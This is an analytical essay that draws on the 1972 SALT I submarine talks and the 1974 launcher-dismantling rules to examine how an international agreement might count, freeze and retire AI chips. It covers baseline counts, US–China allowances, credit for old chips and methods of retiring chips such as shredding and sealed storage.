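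Kissinger's memoirs, which the State Department quotes in its notes to the record, fit this calculation. He wrote that the Soviet Union would have to dismantle 240 older launchers to reach 950 modern ones, or keep the thirty on its H-class boats and stop at 920, which is what it did. Going from 608–652 modern launchers to 920 meant adding 268 to 312, while going from the baseline to the ceiling required retiring only 210 older ones. The difference is again 58 to 102.

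In *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation* (Smith, 1972), Smith suggested terms on which Washington could leave out the diesel boats. He counted 20 boats with 60 old launchers, plus two test boats with 10 modern ones. That night he had second thoughts and cabled that the formula risked looking like "a free ride for the Soviets".

Kissinger replied sharply that the 60 missiles had a range of 300 to 700 miles, that the boats had to surface to fire them, and that they made up less than 3 per cent of the Soviet force. In exchange, he said, the Soviet Union would accept a ceiling and lose 240 launchers. His reply was a good answer about the old boats, but it didn't address the modern launchers that the Soviet Union could now build without retiring older ones, because the G-class boats had dropped out of the count while the number stayed at 740.

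But the free allowance depends on the American estimate. If the Soviet Union really had 48 modern boats with 16 launchers each, it already had 768 modern launchers, plus about 30 on H-class boats. It would have been over the baseline from the start, with no free additions.

### What "under construction" meant

Part of the gap between 41–43 boats and 48 may have come from the definition of a boat under construction. On 3 May the Americans proposed to count launchers on submarines that were on building ways (the slopes where a shipyard assembles a hull), in launch basins, being fitted out or on sea trials. Boats in for conversion or overhaul would count as operational. The Soviet delegation had not accepted this wording when Smith described it to Kissinger in the last days of the talks.

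The Protocol does not define "operational and under construction". Shipyards build sections of a hull before joining them, so a submarine could exist in pieces inside a construction hall and fall outside the American definition. The Soviet count might have included such boats. It might also have been a bargaining position, as Kissinger seems to have thought.

Smith preferred an approach that made the question much less important. His delegation's proposal of 22 May had no baseline number. The first submarine whose hull sections entered a construction hall after signature would count as a replacement, however many boats the Soviet Union had by then. Moscow would have to start dismantling old launchers by the time that submarine began sea trials. Under this rule, which the Americans called "immediate replacement", neither side could gain by exaggerating the size of its fleet.

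On 25 May Smith had the impression that Moscow would accept immediate replacement, and he could not understand why the talks had moved away from it by the evening. Kissinger had offered immediate replacement that afternoon as one of three solutions, but Smirnov wanted to keep discussing the figure of 740.

### How many AI chips there are

Negotiators working on chips would start with much less information than the CIA had about submarines. The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figure of 20.2 million leading AI chips from Epoch, but Epoch counts H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the same total, roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

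A treaty that confused chip counts with computing power would shift the balance between countries. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's later data, 何 (2026) writes that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on slower chips. China would therefore have reason to prefer a baseline in chips, which would give it a larger starting share.

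Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalent on 8-bit operations. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion of these a second, according to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The ratios between the A100, H100 and B200 are the same at 8 bits as at 16 bits. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit rate instead, which can make the chip count for half as much as it would if every chip were compared at 16 bits. The parties would have to choose one method before adding up their chips.

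Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch traced 15.7 million to named owners. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and the remaining 3.4 million or so to other owners, some of them unknown. Epoch has identified the facilities that hold about 3 million, or only about 15 per cent of the total, although it searched only for large sites.

The total is also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that for most of its estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. The estimates cover only the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). Epoch doesn't subtract scrapped chips, though it expects these to make little difference because most chips are so new. The CIA's range for all Soviet submarine launchers was only about 6 per cent wide, yet it led to a dispute that nearly delayed the signing.

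The count also goes out of date quickly. Computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the world total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter doubles about every nine months, and that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of computing power in a single quarter.

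Governments could get more accurate counts than these estimates by ordering companies to report what they own. But the other side would have to check those reports, and with public data it could detect only a very large error.

### Half-built data centres and undelivered chips

Even with perfect records, the parties would have to decide when a chip enters the count. Epoch's total, for example, measures sales, and sellers usually record a sale when they deliver to an immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chips then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start running.

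| When a chip enters the count | World total at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| When the seller records the sale | about 20 million |
| When it is running, if installation takes one quarter | about 16 million |
| When it is running, if installation takes two quarters | about 12 million |

If one party counted sales and the other counted running chips, the first could start with a baseline two-thirds higher for the same equipment.

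Letting each side finish its half-built silos worked fairly well in 1972 because each silo holds one launcher. A half-built data centre is harder to count because its computing power depends on which chips are installed. A 10-megawatt site could power 10,000 H100s, or enough B200s to equal about 16,000 H100s. An owner that had not yet chosen its chips could claim whichever model gave the highest figure.

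Planned capacity is also much larger than built capacity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 was in the low double digits. If OpenAI could count 12 planned gigawatts, its part of the baseline would be more than six times the power it had at the end of 2025.

Counting chips but not buildings would be safer. A company could still finish its data centre, just as the Soviet Union could finish its silos, but it would have to fill the building with chips already in the count or with new ones that it had offset. Companies would object that they had committed billions of dollars before the rule existed. Negotiators might give them longer to comply rather than raise the baseline, because a higher baseline would be a permanent concession.

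Orders should probably not count either. They are so easy to place and cancel that a party that expected a freeze could inflate its baseline with orders it never meant to pay for. They are also very large. The think tank IFP reports that in October 2025 Nvidia expected a backlog of $500 billion for its two newest chip generations over 2025 and 2026.

Finished chips can also take months to reach the buyer's country. IFP reports that by early March 2026 Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 has the same computing rate as an H100, so this stockpile had more than half the computing capacity that Epoch attributed to Chinese companies at the end of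 2025. A draft agreement would have to specify whether such chips count toward the total of the seller's country, the buyer's country or the place where they are stored.

New models raise a similar problem. Nvidia had started to ship its Rubin chips by autumn 2026, but Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no Rubin sales in its latest financial quarter, which ended in July. A baseline that relied on company accounts could therefore miss the world's fastest chips. The simplest cut-off is to count every chip that is finished, has a serial number and is in a declared place on the agreed date.

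Whatever definition is used, the baseline would probably still be somewhat inflated. Suppose Country A, which has 1,189,000 H100-equivalents, persuades the other side to accept a baseline 10 per cent too high, an error near the low end of the range for 1972. It could then add about 119,000 H100-equivalents without retiring any chips. That is enough to switch on 52,000 B200s, or to carry out four more training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time.

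### The rush to build before signature

A party can also raise its baseline honestly, by buying more chips before the agreement starts. The SALT negotiators knew about this risk, and in May 1972 the two delegations agreed to observe the terms from the day of signature, although the agreement did not enter into force until October. A chip agreement would need a similar promise. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.6 times a year, it would increase by about 40 per cent in 130 days, the gap between signature and entry into force for SALT.

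The *Interim Agreement* still left a gap of five weeks between the signing and the start of the ban on new silos. That gap was hard to exploit because silos take a long time to dig. But five weeks of chip deliveries at the current rate would increase the stock by about 10 per cent, as much as the padding in the Country A example.

Most of the rush would come earlier, during the talks. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. At the current rate, the stock of chips would grow about elevenfold in that time, even if nobody was trying to beat a deadline.

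One remedy is to set the baseline by an earlier date, ideally before anyone expected an agreement. The parties could reconstruct a past count, at least roughly, from sales records and serial numbers. But they would then have to give up any chips they had bought since. If the reference date were six months before signature, nearly 40 per cent of the chips in use at signature would be over the limit. A government that had bought heavily in those months would be unlikely to sign.

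Another option is to pause deliveries during the talks. That would hurt the country that is behind and give the other a reason to prolong them.

Smith's immediate replacement formula might suit chips better than it suited submarines. For every new chip delivered after the agreement was signed, the owner would have to prove that it had retired an equivalent amount of old capacity. Country A would gain nothing by claiming 1.3 million H100-equivalents instead of 1,189,000, because there would be no baseline that it could later build up to. Enforcing the rule would require a good record of new chips leaving the factory, which should be easier to get than a complete count of the old ones.

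The formula would not stop a rush to build up before signature or reveal hidden chips. Inspectors would still want an inventory to recognise chips that should not be there. But the inventory could take months to complete and correct, and the offset rule could start without it.

### Unequal ceilings for the United States and China

A freeze at current levels would lock in a very large American lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. The gap may be widening, since the American share of new capacity in the first half of 2026 was reportedly 78 per cent. In SALT I the Soviet ceiling for submarine launchers was only about a third higher than the American one, and even that was hard to defend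 in Washington.

The reasoning behind the 1972 numbers would favour a higher Chinese allowance. The Americans officially rejected the Soviet argument about submarine bases, but Kissinger came close to accepting it in private. On 25 May he told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the extra boats and missiles were "a compensation for geographic inequality".

A higher ceiling alone would not help China, though. The Soviet Union could add submarine launchers because it was giving up launchers on land, which the submarine baseline did not include. If a chip agreement put every AI chip in a single count and required an equal exchange, no party's total could ever rise above its baseline, whatever the ceiling. The negotiators would have to do one of two things:

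- They could limit a smaller category, such as chips in very large clusters, and let parties add to it by retiring chips elsewhere.
- They could give China an explicit free allowance, so that it had to offset new chips only after reaching an agreed total.

With a world total of 50 million H100-equivalents and the shares above, the United States would have about 36 million and China 5 million. If the second option let China double its stock before the offset rule applied, China would reach 10 million, still less than a third of the American total. Both sides would know the size of the concession, whereas in 1972 the free allowance came from a number whose meaning had changed overnight.

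China might struggle to use such an allowance. The Soviet Union built its own submarines, but Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Most of the extra 5 million would have to come from American designers and would be subject to American export controls. Beijing would probably want export licences as part of the deal, and it might regard a ceiling without them as worthless. SALT I offers a precedent for a largely nominal allowance. Smirnov described the American limit of 44 submarines as 41 plus three that, according to a letter, the United States would not use.

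Smuggled chips would make China's baseline especially hard to agree on. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It does not include them in the 1.12 million. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch's range.

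If China declared these chips, its baseline could rise by more than half, and it would be admitting that its companies had bought them in breach of American law. If it didn't declare them, it would begin the agreement with a large secret reserve. The United States would probably do better to offer an amnesty and count the chips, since they would be less dangerous inside the inventory than outside it.

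In the 1972 talks, the Americans supplied the numbers and names for Soviet weapons when the Soviets did not want to confirm them. Kissinger told the Soviet negotiators that they did not have to confirm his figure for the G-class missiles. This approach would be harder to use with chips because inspectors would need serial numbers, which Nvidia could use to look up the first buyer.

### Allied chips and rented chips

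An agreement on chips would raise much the same question as Semenov's statement about NATO submarines, which was whether to count other countries' holdings towards the American total. His limit of 800 launchers left 144, on 9 boats, for Britain and France. Counting them would have raised the American number by 22 per cent. About 18 per cent of AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If China insisted on adding all of it to the American total, that total would rise by 25 per cent.

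That would be unfair, since many of those countries are not American allies and some sell computing power to Chinese firms. But China could reasonably worry about the growth of computing power there. In 1972 the United States could reject the Soviet claim because Britain and France had few submarines and could not build many more in five years, whereas chips can move to a new country in months. Epoch AI says that projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. If the United States and China both stopped adding to their totals, chipmakers would have a strong incentive to sell to everyone else, and American and Chinese companies could then rent those chips over the internet.

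The SALT I negotiators never had to decide how to count rented submarines. Suppose a Chinese company rents 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia from an American cloud provider. A treaty could count the chips towards Malaysia because they are located there, the United States because an American company owns them, or China because a Chinese company uses them.

Location is the easiest to check, because inspectors can visit a building and the host government has legal power over it. It also has the largest loophole, since a party could put its new data centres in a country that had not signed.

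Counting by ownership would close much of that loophole, because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is close to the 72 per cent located in the United States, but the two figures measure different things, since these companies also have data centres abroad. Ownership can be unclear, though, because some data centres belong to joint ventures and others serve as security for loans.

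Counting chips by who uses them is closest to what the parties care about, but use changes too fast to serve as a baseline. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and rented nearly all of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI. That one contract would have changed a user-based count by that amount, even though the chips stayed where they were.

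The most workable rule is probably to count chips towards the host country if it is a party to the agreement, and towards the owner's country if it is not. The chips in Malaysia would count towards Malaysia if it had signed and towards the United States if it had not. This would avoid counting any chip twice and give both powers a reason to bring host countries into the agreement.

The rule would still miss chips that a company in a non-member country owns at home and rents to foreigners. To cover those chips, each party would have to count them towards its total when its own companies rent large numbers of them from abroad, and require the companies to report these rentals.

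## Deciding which old capacity earns credit

Once the parties have a starting count, they need a test for which old equipment a party can hand in for credit. If broken or abandoned equipment qualified, a party could add new capacity without giving up anything it was using.

### The 1964 test

The *Interim Agreement* gave credit only for launchers on older submarines and for ICBM launchers "of older types deployed prior to 1964", so Soviet launchers for newer missiles, such as the SS-9 and SS-11, earned no credit.

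The 1964 cutoff applied to types of launcher, not individual launchers. Nine days before the signing, Kissinger (1972) sent Smith the text of a Soviet instruction that referred to launchers "built before 1964". But under the final wording, a launcher finished in 1965 could still earn credit if others of its type were in service by the end of 1963. A rule based on type was probably easier to check, because each side could recognise a type from satellite photographs without working out when each site was finished.

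A launcher earned full credit even if it held no missile or was not ready to fire one.

### What the old launchers were worth

The Soviet Union had 209 older land-based launchers, 190 for the SS-7 missile and 19 for the SS-8, according to the CIA's October 1972 intelligence estimate, *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*. Of these, 134 stood on open pads and 75 were in clustered silos. Neither kind had much chance of surviving an American attack. The CIA thought this weakness almost certainly helped make the exchange attractive to Moscow, since submarines at sea are much harder to find.

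The old launchers could still do damage if the Soviet Union fired first. A crew could probably launch a second missile from an open pad two to four hours after the first. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office describe the older missiles as most useful in a first strike, which gave Washington a reason to want them gone.

Some of the pads may already have been out of use. US intelligence had evidence that some SS-7 sites were at reduced readiness. Every agency except the Air Force thought the most likely explanation was that the Soviets had begun to shut them down, though an overhaul was also possible. If the majority was right, Moscow could later claim full credit for pads it had already given up.

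The 54 American launchers in the same category held a much better missile, the Titan II. It entered service in 1963, just in time to pass the date test, and carried a nine-megaton warhead, according to *Titan II*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. That was the largest the United States ever put on an ICBM. A crew could launch the missile from its silo in just under a minute, according to the Titan Missile Museum's *Titan II History*.

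The United States kept its Titans throughout the agreement. It had no new submarine to trade them for, since even a faster programme could not have delivered its next missile submarine before 1978. According to a U.S. Space Force history, the Air Force ordered the Titans deactivated in April 1982, four and a half years after the agreement's five-year term ended.

### A real limit or a licence to modernise?

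Critics in Washington thought the Soviet Union was getting new weapons in return for giving up nearly worthless ones. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American SALT delegation, told senators that Moscow could reach 950 submarine launchers "through substitutions for certain old systems" (Van Cleave, 1972, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*). He argued that the agreement did not stop the expected growth of the Soviet threat, and that the ordinary modernisation it seemed to encourage was now the main danger.

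The negotiators' words support part of his case. In the State Department record of the Moscow talks, Kissinger said that the missiles on the old submarines were antiquated, and that he was asking Moscow only to destroy its "old toy submarines". Gromyko complained in reply that the Americans were trying to include "obsolete units" in the count. The US Defense Department had wanted a much stricter test, under which the Soviet Union would have traded in modern SS-9s. Kissinger mentioned the idea to Gromyko and then laughed it off.

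The administration defended the agreement by comparing it with what might have happened without it. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year, and Kissinger's office expected it to have 80 to 85 modern boats and more than 1,000 launchers within five years if nothing stopped it. The State Department has published Kissinger's reply to Senator Henry Jackson's criticisms, in which he argued that the agreement limited this buildup and did not stop anything the Americans had planned.

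Van Cleave distrusted such forecasts. He pointed out that officials had repeatedly predicted that Soviet construction would level off, and had begun to project a fleet of more than 90 boats only when they had an agreement to defend. The CIA estimate partly supports him. The agency concluded that if the agreement lapsed in 1977, Soviet submarine forces would probably change very little in the near term, because the Soviets would be busy until the end of the decade building up to the levels the agreement already allowed.

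But the Soviet Union did have to give up older launchers as it added new submarines. By late October 1976, it had to have dismantled, or started to dismantle, 123 of them, according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976). Until then it had dismantled only old ICBM launchers and none on submarines.

The ceiling and the one-for-one exchange therefore did limit the number of launchers, and would have done so whichever ones the Soviet Union scrapped. The 1964 test determined how much the Soviet Union lost in each exchange. On that point Van Cleave was largely right, because the test let Moscow give up the weapons it needed least.

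### Launchers that were never in the count

Soon after the signing, American officials noticed that the Protocol gave credit for launchers on "older submarines" without requiring that the submarines be nuclear-powered. The Soviet Union had kept its diesel-powered G-class submarines out of the baseline, so it might have claimed credit for about 60 old missiles that had never counted against it.

The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* record Kissinger telling a group of senior officials in June 1972 that it would be "senseless" for the Soviets to leave the boats out of the count and then claim a right to replace them. The group agreed and decided to send Moscow a statement of the American interpretation. An agreement on chips could avoid the problem by giving credit only for chips that were in the baseline or that a party added later under the rule.

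The United States also had old launchers outside the count. It had shut down 177 for its Atlas and Titan I missiles by the end of 1966 and never claimed credit for them. In early 1975, the Soviet side nevertheless used the Standing Consultative Commission to question their condition, apparently worried that the Americans had not dismantled them thoroughly enough to prevent a quick return to service.

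According to the account published by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the United States answered that these launchers were obsolete and that neither the agreement nor its dismantling procedures covered them. The Americans still gave some information to show that nobody could reactivate them easily or quickly, and the discussion ended in mid-1975. Chips that a company retired before an agreement could cause the same suspicion, particularly if they were still in a warehouse. Declaring them at the start would be sensible, even though they would earn no credit.

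### How long AI chips stay useful

A date test works best when age is a good guide to usefulness, but for AI chips age is only a rough guide. In their 2025 accounts, Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Companies can run chips for longer than these accounting assumptions. Microsoft's cloud service withdrew its V100 servers in September 2025, eight years after Nvidia launched that chip.

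Old chips can also earn money for years. In November 2025, the chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave said its A100s, a 2020 model, were fully booked. He added that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95 per cent of the original price. The same month, a Google executive said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still in full use. Both companies had an interest in saying so, since investors were asking whether AI chips lose value faster than companies assume in their accounts.

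Chips also fail. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their built-in memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about nine faults a year per 100 chips. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because a reset or repair can return some chips to service.

The cut-off date in SALT I was more than eight years before the signing. If the stock of AI chips had always grown at its recent rate of 2.6 times a year, chips more than eight years old would make up about 0.05 per cent of it. A rule with that cut-off would effectively ban new chips, because hardly anyone would have enough old ones to trade.

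The Soviet launchers that could earn credit, including about 30 on H-class submarines, made up roughly 10 per cent of the Soviet total. To make the same proportion of AI chips eligible, negotiators would have to set the cut-off only about two and a half years before the agreement. If they signed at the end of 2026, the eligible chips would include many H100s, which are closer to the still-capable Titan II than to an obsolete SS-7 on an open pad.

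### What credit does to working capacity

Suppose Country A hands in old chips worth 100,000 H100-equivalents and switches on 44,000 B200s with the same combined computing rate. Its official total stays the same, but the effect on its working capacity depends on what the old chips were doing.

| Old chips handed in | Change in working capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| In full use | none |
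| Idle for lack of power | +65,000 to +100,000 |
| Broken before the baseline date | +100,000 |
| In use but due for replacement anyway | none |

Chips can sit idle for lack of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. New chips need power too, but Country A could free some up by switching off its slowest chips. The B200s would draw about 44 megawatts, as much as 110,000 A100s, which together provide only 35,000 H100-equivalents. Country A could store those A100s, scrap the idle H100s and gain 65,000 H100-equivalents of working capacity. It could then hand in the stored A100s for its next exchange.

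Whether a broken chip should earn credit depends on when it failed. Credit for a chip that was already dead on the baseline date would add capacity, while replacing one that failed later only returns the owner to its starting level. Without credit for later failures, Country A's stock would shrink every year. If 9% of its chips failed permanently each year, which is probably an overestimate, it would lose about 107,000 H100-equivalents in the first year. Some governments might welcome this decline, but it would turn a freeze into a gradual reduction, so the parties should choose it openly.

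Chips due for replacement are the closest match to the Soviet launchers. Giving credit for them does not raise working capacity, but the owner gives up nothing it wanted to keep. If Country A's chips were spread evenly over a six-year life, about 198,000 H100-equivalents would come due each year, enough credit for 87,000 B200s. But far fewer would come due in the first years of an agreement, because most AI chips are new. Country A would then have to give up chips it still wanted, so the rule would restrict it most at the beginning.

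### Age, proof of operation or a higher ratio

Negotiators could deny credit for idle or broken chips in several ways. Suppose Country A offers chips totaling 100,000 H100-equivalents, of which 60,000 are running, 20,000 idle and 20,000 broken.

| Rule | New capacity allowed | Working capacity given up | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for one, no test | 100,000 | 60,000 | +40,000 |
| Age cut-off that the whole batch passes | 100,000 | 60,000 | +40,000 |
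| Proof of recent operation | 60,000 | 60,000 | none |
| Ratio of 1.5 to one | 67,000 | 60,000 | +7,000 |

An age cut-off can't distinguish dead chips from working ones made in the same year. It also adds little if chips are exchanged by computing rate, because an A100 then already earns less than a third of the credit of an H100.

A higher ratio helps, but only if the negotiators can guess how much of the batch works:

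*ratio needed = 1 ÷ share of the offered capacity that was working*

For this batch, the ratio would need to be 1.67. But Country A chooses what to offer, and it would hand in its idle and broken chips first. At a ratio of 1.5, those 40,000 would still entitle it to about 27,000 H100-equivalents of new capacity without reducing its working total. If every chip in the batch is dead, Country A gains at any ratio. A high ratio would also penalise a party that honestly gave up working chips.

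Requiring proof of operation would address the problem directly. An owner could provide records showing that a chip had done substantial work during, say, nine of the previous twelve months. A short demonstration for inspectors would expose broken chips but not idle ones.

Owners could cheat by running idle chips on pointless work. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity for an H100 costs about $490, a small fraction of the chip's price. But an owner that lacked electricity could not do this on a large scale, so the test should work fairly well against the kind of idleness Nadella described.

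The best test is probably proof that a chip ran recently, with an exception for chips that worked on the baseline date and failed afterwards. A ratio of retired to new capacity slightly above one to one could then allow for mistakes and false records.

### China's exchange rule for steel furnaces

China has tried ratios above one to one in its steel industry. Under a rule that took effect in 2018, a company could build a new iron or steel furnace only if it or another company retired old capacity. In regions with severe air pollution, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology required companies to retire at least 1.25 tonnes of annual capacity for each new tonne. In 2021 it raised the minimum to 1.5 tonnes in the most polluted regions and set it at 1.25 for most projects elsewhere. Electric furnaces, which the ministry wanted to encourage, could replace old capacity one for one.

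Companies could buy capacity from one another, so even a defunct furnace might be worth money. The ministry refused credit for capacity if the owner had already removed the main equipment, or if the plant had received government support to close. Industry analysts still complained that some companies claimed credit for furnaces that had stood idle for years. Such swaps reduce capacity on paper but increase how much the industry can produce.

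Chinese steel output rose from about 930 million tonnes in 2018 to more than a billion in 2020, even though the rule was supposed to reduce capacity. The exchanges may still have worked, because steelmakers can also produce more by running their existing furnaces harder. But the increase does show that a ratio on paper is a poor guide to actual production.

In August 2024, the ministry told local governments to stop approving new exchanges. It cited poor implementation and weak supervision, and warned that it would treat any further approvals as illegal additions to capacity. In October 2025, it published a draft rule that set a nationwide minimum ratio of 1.5 to one.

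The steel programme is an imperfect guide to chips. A blast furnace can last for decades and cannot move, whereas a company can ship thousands of chips to another site in a few days. China's steel industry had far more capacity than it needed, so idle furnaces were common. AI companies have mostly been short of computing power and have little reason to leave working chips switched off if they can get electricity, so idle chips should be less common at first.

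Companies have no reason to keep broken A100s today, but an offset rule could give them one. If each broken chip could count toward permission to install a new one, companies would start saving them and buying them from others.

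## Retiring chips so that they stay retired

Credit for an old chip makes sense only if the chip stays out of use. Otherwise a company could hand in 1,000 H100s, install new chips in exchange, and then plug the H100s back in.

SALT I raised the same problem, because a crew could repair a damaged silo or bring new equipment to an abandoned pad. To deal with it, Graybeal and his Soviet counterpart on the Standing Consultative Commission, General G. I. Ustinov, initialled procedures in Geneva on 19 June 1974 that took effect on 3 July.

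### The 1974 standard

The Standing Consultative Commission (1974) agreed on four general requirements for retiring a launcher:

- The launcher had to end up in a condition that ruled out firing missiles from it.
- The other side had to be able to detect any reactivation by national technical means, which in practice meant mainly satellites.
- Reactivation time could "not be substantially less than the time required for new construction".
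- The work could not drag on, and for land-based launchers the limit was four months after the replacement submarine began sea trials.

Builders can reconstruct almost any pad or silo given enough time, so the negotiators tried to remove the head start that an old one provides rather than make retirement irreversible. If repairing an old silo takes as long as digging a new one, and satellites can detect both, a government that wants to cheat gains little from having the old one.

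The procedures then listed the work that crews had to do at each kind of site.

| Step | Soft pad | Silo |
|---|---|---|
| Take away missiles, warheads and mobile equipment | yes | yes |
| Dismantle and take away fixed launch, handling and fuelling equipment | yes | yes |
| Demolish the main structure | at least a 20-metre circle of the pad, plus the control bunker | doors, door rails, exhaust ducts, launch tube and headworks |
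| Take away fuel storage tanks | yes | no separate rule |
| Wait before covering the site with earth | six months | six months, with the silo open |

Removing the missiles disabled a launcher immediately, but trucks could bring the missiles back. The demolition made reactivation slow. To reuse a pad, a crew would have had to lay new concrete, rebuild the bunker and install new tanks. A silo would have needed a new door, a new tube and new headworks (the heavy structure around its mouth).

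Leaving the hole open for six months gave analysts several chances to confirm from satellite photographs that the launch tube was gone. They needed that time because cloud can hide a site from a photographic satellite for weeks, and in 1974 American satellites still dropped their film to Earth in capsules. If crews could have filled silos immediately, they might have buried intact ones.

The CIA applied these steps strictly. In October 1976 it found 20 Soviet launchers where crews had essentially finished the demolition but left equipment and dismantled parts at the site, which would make rebuilding faster. It did not count these launchers among the 39 or more it considered fully retired.

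Submarines needed different rules because they move. A navy could scrap the boat, cut out its missile section or, on some older boats, remove the launch tubes together with the part of the hull above them. Crews had to work in the open and keep the tube hatches open throughout. They could do the work only at shipyards on named coasts, so the other side knew where to point its satellites. The two sides settled the clause on shipyards last, a few hours before the initialling.

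### What START I added

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991 (START I) required more thorough demolition. Under its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1991), a crew had to dig out a silo to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. The hole had to stay visible for 90 days after the work ended. Before starting, the crew had to move missiles and support equipment at least a kilometre away, which made the work easier to follow by satellite.

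Neither side had the right to inspect the demolition of silos. *START I*, an American legal commentary on the treaty, explains that satellites could monitor it well enough. Mobile missiles, which could leave their bases by road or rail, were monitored much more closely. The owner gave 30 days' notice and brought each missile to a designated facility. Inspectors confirmed its type, read its unique identifier, and watched as workers destroyed the rocket stages and crushed, cut or blew up the casings. The owner could keep the warheads and salvage the guidance electronics.

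According to the commentary, Soviet crews working under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles cut sections off the vehicles that launched SS-23 missiles, then welded sections back onto some of them. START I therefore required crews to shorten the chassis of each road-mobile launcher by at least 0.78 metres and banned any attachment that lengthened it again.

### Five ways to retire a chip

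AI chips can be moved and hidden, which makes them more like mobile missiles than silos. To add its 200,000 B200s without raising its total computing rate, Country A has to retire 600,000 A100s and about 266,000 H100s. If these 866,000 chips are in eight-chip servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each, the servers weigh roughly 14,000 tonnes and fill about 550 shipping containers. One container of H100 servers would hold about 1,600 chips, a hundred times the number that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep together outside a declared facility. Satellite images might show a truck carrying that container, but not what was inside.

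The 1974 comparison with new construction also works differently for chips. Turning a blank wafer into a finished AI chip in a working server takes very roughly four to six months, so a retired chip should take at least that long to bring back into service.

| Method | Time to return to use | What an inspector could see | Cost to the owner | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | never; the owner needs a new chip | the serial number and the destruction | all resale value | the owner substitutes another chip |
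| Sealed storage | days to weeks | seals, camera footage and sample counts | storage, plus lost use and falling value | the government breaks the seals |
| Power-off under monitoring | minutes to hours | power use, network traffic and the chips in place | lost use and an occupied hall | the government expels the inspectors and switches on |
| Permanent electronic disabling | unknown | a chip that does not respond | nearly all resale value | engineers find a way to undo it |
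| Sale abroad | none; the buyer can run it on arrival | shipment and delivery | none, since the owner is paid | the seller rents the chips back |

Physical destruction comes closest to the 1974 standard. Shredding the package that contains the processor and its memory leaves nothing to reactivate, so the owner can only replace the lost computing power by buying a new chip. Inspectors have to watch the shredding because satellites can't observe it, but they don't have to check the chip again afterward.

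Destruction is also expensive. At 2025 prices, Country A's 266,000 H100s would have cost about $8 billion new. If used ones sold for half that, shredding them would destroy about $4 billion of resale value, not counting the A100s. Scher and colleagues' proposal would add to the cost by banning owners from salvaging or reselling components without permission. START I was more lenient about guidance electronics, and a chip agreement could probably treat power supplies and cooling parts the same way, as long as the processor and memory were destroyed.

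Even destroying chips doesn't delay rearmament as long as destroying silos did. Scher and colleagues point out that in a world without AI chips, a country that broke the agreement would face a long delay because it would have to build up chip production first. Under an offset rule, however, factories keep running, so a country that could seize or divert their output might replace its shredded H100s within months.

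Sealed storage is much cheaper and fairly easy to monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. About 550 containers would add little to that. Inspectors would probably notice a broken seal quickly, so storage meets the 1974 requirement on detection. It fails the one on reactivation time, because a government that no longer cared about being detected could have the chips running again within weeks if it had a hall ready.

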